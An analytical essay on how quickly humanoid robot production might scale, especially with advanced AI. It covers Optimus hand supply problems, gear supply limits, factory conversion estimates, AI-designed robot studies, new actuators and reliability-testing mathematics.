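Some of Tesla's Optimus robots sat unused in 2025, mostly complete but without hands or lower forearms, The Information reported. According to DIGITIMES, Tesla also put off buying more parts until it had finished revising the hardware, which it expected to take about two months, and it tested hands from at least three suppliers. A supplier that had just tooled up for the old part would have had to wait, and perhaps retool.

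Replacing a part with a new kind also loses some of the savings from experience. Suppose that hands make up a third of a robot's cost, and that ten doublings have brought the total from $100,000 down to $10,700. The rest of the robot then costs about $7,200. If a new kind of hand cost $33,300, as the first hands did, the robot would cost about $40,500, nearly four times as much. This is an extreme case, because a new hand would use some familiar motors and sensors, and its makers could expand quickly to meet existing demand.

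Hand prices can fall quickly. High-end hands that cost tens of thousands of yuan a few years ago now sell for around 10,000 yuan ($1,490), industry insiders told Tao and Zhang. That is less than a tenth of the Wuji hand's price, and if such a hand lasted as long, each grasp would cost about half a cent instead of 5.3 cents. But the insiders didn't say how long the cheaper hands last, and a more durable hand might need a different drive, with its own suppliers and experience curve.

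Simpler designs would raise the limit. Denain and Rivière note that warehouse work and light manufacturing do not require fully dexterous hands. A robot with grippers and a wheeled base would need no finger reducers and might not need the six planetary ones either. If its designers also replaced the four cycloidal reducers with strain wave gears, it would need at most 16 strain wave gears, and a supply of 12 million would be enough for 750,000 robots. For jobs that such a robot can do, production could start growing before anyone settles on a design for the hand.

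### Why the two estimates differ

Todd's billion robots a year is at least 100 times the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. Part of the gap is due to timing, since Todd allows five years, while the Epoch AI scenario ends after three and spends most of one building factories. If output then kept growing at the wartime rates, by a factor of 3.5 to 5.5 a year, it would reach a billion robots a year between late 2033 and early 2035, six to seven years after the surge in demand. However, this would take about 2,000 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and no industry in the study grew so fast from such a large base.

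Todd estimates that most of those factories already exist as car factories. Todd measures their capacity by weight, which gives nine robots for each car they could make. Denain and Rivière instead measure it by floor space, using Agility's RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where Agility plans to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will make 60 percent of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot a year, so they could make roughly one robot in place of each car. Converting every car factory in the world would then yield about 80 million robots a year.

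Neither measure is reliable yet. The weight measure doesn't account for the number of precise parts that workers have to make and fit. The floor-space figure comes from a factory that now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, and a mature line might make many more in the same space. But 80 million is probably the safer figure for planning, because it comes from a plan for a humanoid factory, while nobody has shown that a car plant can make as many tonnes of robots as it does of cars.

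Denain and Rivière leave AI out of their study, whereas Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than any in history. The 17-year route that uses no car factories would then take between two and nine years. There is no precedent to check this guess against. It also applies only to copying a finished robot, and Tesla's suppliers are still trying to keep up with a design that keeps changing.

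## How long the missing design work would take with advanced AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made a bolder guess than Todd's. He thinks that within about a year of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), the world could be making a billion humanoids a year, most of them much more sophisticated than today's.

In Kokotajlo's account, the AI would study two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Ford, along with the blueprints and prototypes of current humanoids. Within a week it could plan how to refit existing factories to make a million slightly better robots a year. Carrying out the plan would take six months. He argues that competence can overcome practical obstacles, citing SpaceX, which seems to work about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. He expects a superintelligent AI to outdo SpaceX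 by at least as much.

Production would have to grow even faster in the second half of that year, because going from a million robots a year to a billion takes ten doublings, or one every 18 days over six months. The week of design work also covers only a slight improvement to a robot that already does the job. One reader asked Kokotajlo whether today's robots might be too clumsy for the most important work, in which case human engineers might need a decade or more just to reach 10,000 good ones a year. Supporters of the fast view can answer that a factory could make do with robots that often need plugging in, wear out after a year and take twice as long over fine work.

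An Inference Magazine essay predicts slower progress. A researcher can test a better language model entirely inside a computer, but someone has to build a new actuator to find out whether it works. The essay predicts that very good AI will "minimise, but not totally eliminate, iteration cycles", so making and testing prototypes would limit how fast designs improve. In his discussion with Cotra, Lee is even more pessimistic, allowing 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human physical abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. He thinks the fall in manufacturing cost is predictable once production has started, but the time it takes to make a robot durable is not.

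A simple formula shows what separates the two views. If engineers need N rounds of design, then

development time = N × (thinking + building + testing)

Suppose designing a new robot hand takes four rounds, each with three months of thinking, one of building and two of testing (all illustrative figures). The project would take two years. An AI that did the thinking instantly would cut that to one year. If better simulations also halved the number of rounds, the project would take six months. To get much below that, the AI would have to shorten the building and testing.

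### Robots that AI has already designed

The best evidence on the number of rounds comes from *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study in which four AI coding agents designed small robots to cross obstacles such as a wall, a rope and a seesaw. The agents could use standard snap-together parts, motors and one 3D-printed part of their own design. People built 135 of the robots by hand in about 240 hours, or less than two hours each.

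At first, fifteen robots passed in a simulator based on public data about the parts, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears slid out of mesh. One agent then asked for simple measurements, such as how much weight a joint could hold. A friction pin resisted a torque of 4.5 newton-millimetres, compared with 24.5 in the simulator. The agent corrected the simulator using these measurements and videos of the real runs. After that, 73 percent of the designs that passed in simulation at the two easier levels also worked in reality. The agents watched videos of the remaining failures and redesigned those robots once, which raised the share to 93 percent.

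One round of redesign therefore cut the failure rate from 27 to 7 percent. If each further round removed the same proportion of failures, two more would bring the rate below 1 percent, though the last faults are usually the hardest to fix. The agents also simulated about 95 designs for every one that people built. This supports the fast view because it suggests AI needs few physical rounds once it has measured the parts. But Nehme and colleagues counted a robot as successful if it crossed once in three tries, so their results don't show whether it could cross 10,000 times.

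Fay, Djapri and colleagues (2025), in *House of Dextra*, used a search algorithm to design robot hands that turn an object with their fingers. They report how long it took to get from the start of the search to a working hand:

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| 3D printing | 12.0 |
| Computing the design and its controller | 6.5 |
| Moving from simulation to the real hand | 2.0 |
| Assembly | 0.8 |

The total is about 21 hours, and an infinitely fast computer would cut that by less than a third. Without cameras or touch sensors, the best hand, which had three fingers, turned 15 of 17 unfamiliar objects, while a more human-like hand turned three. However, the algorithm designed each hand for one task, and the best designs for grasping had five fingers. The algorithm also chose only the hand's shape and did not consider materials or new kinds of actuator.

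General-purpose AI models are getting better at the mechanical details of robot design. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) asked four OpenAI models to design a small gorilla-shaped robot, then checked each design for faults such as colliding parts and screws that no tool could reach. GPT-6 Astra's design passed 15 of 23 checks, while the three older models' designs passed 4 to 6. People corrected the remaining faults, printed the robot and ran it. Each model produced only one design, so the exact scores mean little, but the gap between Astra and the others is large.

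A hand for real work is harder to design. *Task2Hand* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that went through 74 versions of a four-fingered hand, with a person guiding the design whenever the evidence was unclear. In simulation, the final hand turned a cylinder to the right angle in 71 percent of attempts, compared with 52 percent for a standard research hand. When the agent worked from scratch without a person, none of its designs could turn an object well in both directions.

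Wang and colleagues have not yet tested the hand's performance on hardware. Their simulator leaves out manufacturing errors, play in the gears, cable stretch and motor overheating. Tesla had to stop building Optimus in 2025 partly because the robot's motors overheated, so a hand could do well in this simulator and still have one of the most serious faults.

Other AI-designed robots have done simpler jobs outside simulation. MIT's *Using generative AI to help robots jump higher and land safely* describes a robot with AI-shaped parts that jumped 41 percent higher than a similar machine. Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) reports that researchers assembled the best three-, four- and five-legged designs from a simulated evolution, and that the robots ran over gravel, mud and tree roots. In *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026), Chen, Zhang and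 colleagues built three flexible, trunk-like robots designed by a language model, and all three completed their task.

These projects show that AI can already design a new robot body and get it working within days, if it can use existing motors and materials. None of them reports a robot that worked under load for months.

### New muscles, skins and gears

If existing motors and sensors aren't good enough for hands, engineers will need new components, which take longer to develop. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding several. ARIA's *Robot Dexterity* describes a £94 million programme that began in 2024. ARIA lists 25 of the programme's 26 funded teams as active and one as closed.

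The actuator projects try to avoid the compromise between weak motors and heavy gearing, and techUK's *Robot Actuators* (2025) describes very different solutions:

| Team | How the actuator works | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Artimus | Voltage squeezes liquid through a soft pouch | First robot hand built |
| Sangtera | Voltage moves droplets by surface tension | Active, aims to fit inside a finger joint |
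| Pliantics | A stretchy sheet changes shape under voltage | Active, trying to lower the voltage |
| Elysium | Voltage stretches bundled fibres, which shrink again when it stops | Active, aims for full-size muscles |
| Wavedrives | Magnets produce a straight push without gears | Active, making it smaller |
| Createc | An electric motor imitates the force of muscle | Active |
| Stellar | Compressed air contracts a braided tube | Closed |

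Artimus has published the most about its progress. In ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on*, the company reports a tenfold rise in force for a given weight since the project began, though it still needs help with slow steps in manufacturing. SEMI, an electronics industry association, reported in 2024 that Artimus's muscles lasted over a million cycles, 50 times as long as before. If each grasp used one cycle, they would last at least 100 days in the warehouse work Pei describes, compared with one or two months for the leading hands. But the muscles may wear out much sooner in a hand that lifts heavy objects than on a test rig. In February 2026, according to RoboticsTomorrow, Artimus was still looking for partners to evaluate its newest muscles in robot hands.

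ARIA's touch sensors use at least three physical effects: one skin conducts more electricity when pressed, another locates pressure from voltage changes across its surface, and a third detects the movement of magnets. The Scottish company Touchlab has a printed skin that already works on the fingertips of the Shadow hand. ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026) describes a robot using this skin to hold a melting piece of ice. Touchlab's founder, Zaki Hussein, says there is still no settled approach to touch sensing, and that sensors that do well in the laboratory can wear out too quickly or give inconsistent readings. Rich Walker of Shadow Robot says a hand that could reliably unscrew lids of different sizes would be meaningful progress.

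The programme next aims to turn such components into products. ARIA plans to choose a partner in February 2027 to run a shared workshop for robotics teams, with funding for an initial 24 months. On this schedule, Britain's new components will not yet have reached the market in early 2029, five years after the programme began. These plans are for human engineers with limited budgets, and AI could shorten some steps much more than others.

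Simulation can replace most trials where engineers already know the physics. Engineers can use it to test finger lengths, joint positions and sensor spacing. ARIA (2025) describes a digital copy of a finger driven by Artimus's muscles, which lets the team study how the finger bends and grips before building it. Vsim, another team in the programme, says its simulator trains a robot to do a task in minutes instead of hours. Electric motors are also well suited to simulation. *A Multi-Agent System for Motor Design Optimization via an FEA-AI Hybrid Approach* (2026) describes AI agents that autonomously set up a motor design problem, run the simulations and find the best design.

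Simulating friction, play and stretch requires some measurements first, as the robots at MIT showed. AI can suggest materials to try for a new muscle or skin, but someone has to make samples to find out how they behave. Wear is harder still to simulate, because how fast a surface wears depends on dirt, lubrication and tiny defects. For example, Inference Magazine says a simulation would be an imperfect substitute for a real touch sensor after a month of intense use.

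### How test hours turn into reliability

Engineers make a machine more reliable by running it until something breaks, finding the cause, fixing it and running it again. In the 1960s, James Duane of General Electric noticed that the results of this process follow a regular pattern. If M is the average time between failures over all the testing so far, and T is the total number of test hours, then

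M₂/M₁ = (T₂/T₁)^α

The exponent α measures how well the engineers learn from failures, and is usually between about 0.3 and 0.6. To find how much testing an improvement requires, we can turn the formula round:

T₂/T₁ = (M₂/M₁)^(1/α)

Raising the MTBF from 100 to 10,000 hours is a hundredfold improvement. If α is 0.4, that takes 100^2.5, or 100,000, times as many test hours as the engineers had at the start. If α is 0.5, it takes 10,000 times as many.

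The calendar time depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose that the engineers have logged 1,000 hours when the MTBF is 100 hours, so they have seen ten failures, and that each test robot runs for 8,000 hours a year. These inputs are illustrative. The total requirement is then 100 million hours at an α of 0.4 and 10 million at 0.5:

| Test robots | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 years | 12.5 years |
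| 1,000 | 12.5 years | 15 months |
| 10,000 | 15 months | 6.5 weeks |
| 100,000 | 6.5 weeks | 5 days |

At 8,000 hours a year each, the 10,000 to 20,000 robots in Tesla's planned Optimus Academy would reach the target of 100 million hours in 7 to 15 months. A company with 100 prototypes could hardly reach it by testing alone. A large fleet of robots that are not yet useful could therefore still be valuable, if its owner records each failure and fixes the cause.

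AI could help most by raising α. It could read the sensor data from every robot, detect that the same joint fails after the same movement, and propose a fix the same day. At an α of 0.6, the hundredfold improvement would take about 2.2 million test hours, which 1,000 robots could log in 14 weeks. The shortest times in the table are still unrealistic, because although an AI can correct a software fault across the fleet overnight, a factory has to make a new gear and someone has to install it in every robot before the next round of testing is useful.

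Starting with proven parts helps even more. The rough estimate for a humanoid with joints as good as an industrial arm's was an MTBF of 1,100 to 4,200 hours. Starting from 1,000 hours, engineers would need a tenfold improvement to reach the target. If they had again seen ten failures, this time in the first 10,000 hours of testing, they would need about 3.2 million hours at an α of 0.4, which 1,000 robots could log in five months. A mobile manipulator with grippers could take this route, but a hand with new artificial muscles would have to start from a much lower MTBF.

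### Why a thousand robots cannot age faster than one

Customers will also want proof that a robot lasts. The simplest test is to run some robots and see whether any fail. If failures happen at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−T/MTBF). For 90 percent confidence in the target, a robot that only just missed it should have no more than a 10 percent chance of passing:

e^(−T/MTBF) = 0.1, so T ≈ 2.3 × MTBF

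To demonstrate a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours, the robots have to run for a total of 23,000 hours without a failure. If there is one failure, the total rises to about 39,000 hours. One robot would need more than two and a half years to complete the failure-free test, but 100 robots could complete it in ten days.

The ten-day test works only if an old robot is no more likely to fail than a new one. That is roughly true of some faults, such as random electronic failures, but gears, tendons and bearings wear out. Engineers often describe wear with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving t hours is

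R(t) = e^(−(t/η)^β)

Here η sets the typical life, and a β above 1 means failures become more likely with age. Suppose a gear has a β of 3 and an η of 5,000 hours, and so an average life of about 4,500 hours. If 100 robots are tested for 230 hours each, the chance that any of these gears fails is about 1 percent. The design would almost certainly pass this test for an average life of 10,000 hours, but nearly every robot would break down within its first year of continuous work.

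Adding more robots cannot solve this, because some of them still have to run long enough for the gear to wear out. At normal speed and load, 10,000 hours takes 14 months of nonstop running, and the 16,000-hour minimum for an industrial arm takes 22 months.

Accelerated testing can shorten the wait. The easiest way is to cut out idle time. A robot hand that makes 10,000 grasps a day in a warehouse takes 100 days to reach a million, but a test rig that closes the hand every two seconds reaches a million in 23 days. Engineers can also increase the load. A ball bearing's life is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of its load, so doubling the load cuts the life to about an eighth, and a test equivalent to 10,000 hours of normal use takes about 52 days.

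However, the higher load may melt grease or crack a part that would survive normal use. The test may also miss slow processes such as corrosion or the hardening of rubber with age. Bearing makers know how far they can raise the load because they have generations of data to compare their results with. Nobody has such data for a new artificial muscle, so its makers would have to run some samples at normal load to learn how the results compare.

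Measuring wear before anything breaks can also save time, and AI should be good at it. If the play in a gear grows steadily for 1,000 hours, a model can predict when it will become too large. Such predictions fail when a part shows little change for months and then breaks suddenly, as metal can when a crack spreads.

A company could also start production before it knew how long its robots would last. At Binder's prices and wages, a $30,000 robot that works at human speed pays for itself in 1,000 hours, and six weeks of testing would show whether it lasts that long. The factory could then make robots while the longest-running test machines stayed a few months ahead of those in use, so that each new kind of wear appeared in testing first. This is a good argument for the fast view, because production wouldn't have to wait for the long test. The risk is that a fault appears after a million robots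 have shipped, and the company has to replace the same part in all of them.

### From the first sale to volume production

Earlier robots took very different lengths of time to get from their first customers to production in quantity:

| Machine | First commercial use | Production in quantity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba robot vacuum | 2002 | A million sold by 2004 | 2 years |
| Quadrupeds | Boston Dynamics leases Spot from 2019 | 81,000 made by all companies in 2025 | 6 years |
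| Industrial arms | Unimate at General Motors, 1961 | Large numbers from the 1990s | About 30 years |

The three machines reached different production volumes, so the times are only roughly comparable. Unlike a humanoid, the Roomba had few moving parts, could be built in existing electronics factories, and would only miss a patch of carpet if it made a mistake.

Quadruped robots are probably the closest precedent, since they use similar motors, gears and balance software. Boston Dynamics built a running quadruped, BigDog, in 2005. It took 14 years to get from that prototype to a leased product, and six more for production to reach 81,000 a year. The growth rate that Denain and Rivière give implies that companies made fewer than 7,000 in 2022. Better AI would have shortened the 14 years of development most, because much of the work was learning to control the legs. But the company also had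 to replace BigDog's noisy petrol engine and hydraulics with batteries and electric motors, which AI could not have done without suitable batteries.

Industrial arms spread slowly for reasons that AI would have only partly removed. The Unimate was hydraulic and stored its movements on a magnetic drum. Electric arms controlled by microprocessors arrived in the 1970s, after the chip industry had made the processors cheap. AI could have raised demand by programming the arms for more kinds of work, but it would still have had to wait for the chips. Today's robot makers can already buy good processors, cameras and batteries, which is one reason to expect humanoids to spread faster than arms did.

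A working design does not guarantee fast growth. Lee visited the delivery robot company Starship six years before his discussion with Cotra and thought its robots, simple boxes on wheels, would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits held them back. Advanced AI could reduce the need for human help, and much higher demand for robot labour would change the profits, so robots may spread faster in a world with advanced AI than Starship's have.

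These figures give a rough timetable for AI-led design, again with illustrative inputs. A wheeled robot with grippers and proven joints might need a few months of fleet testing, less than the six to nine months it takes to build a Chinese factory. A new hand with existing kinds of motor might need three rounds, each with one month of building and two of accelerated testing, so it would be ready for production in nine months. A 14-month test at normal load would bring the total to just under two years. A hand that depends on a new muscle or skin would probably need longer rounds, and nobody yet knows how many.
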